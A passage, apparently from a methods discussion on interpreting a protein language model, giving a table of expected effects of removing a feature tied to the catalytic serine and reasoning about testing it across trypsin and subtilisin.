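| None in these predictions | No change | No change |
| Local motif around the serine | Little change | Change mainly near the serine |
| Trypsin family | Harder to predict | Harder to predict |
| Catalytic triad | Harder to predict | Little change |

A result in trypsin that fits the last row should also hold in subtilisin, where the triad residues come in a different order and have different surroundings. If it doesn't, the feature may store a link between segments that is specific to trypsins.

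If removing the feature changes nothing, other features may be supplying the same information, so the researcher should simultaneously remove every feature that marks the serine. If hiding the serine also makes no difference, even with the histidine's neighbours hidden, the model is predicting the histidine from other parts of the protein, and no feature at the serine could matter to that prediction, however closely the feature matches the catalytic site.
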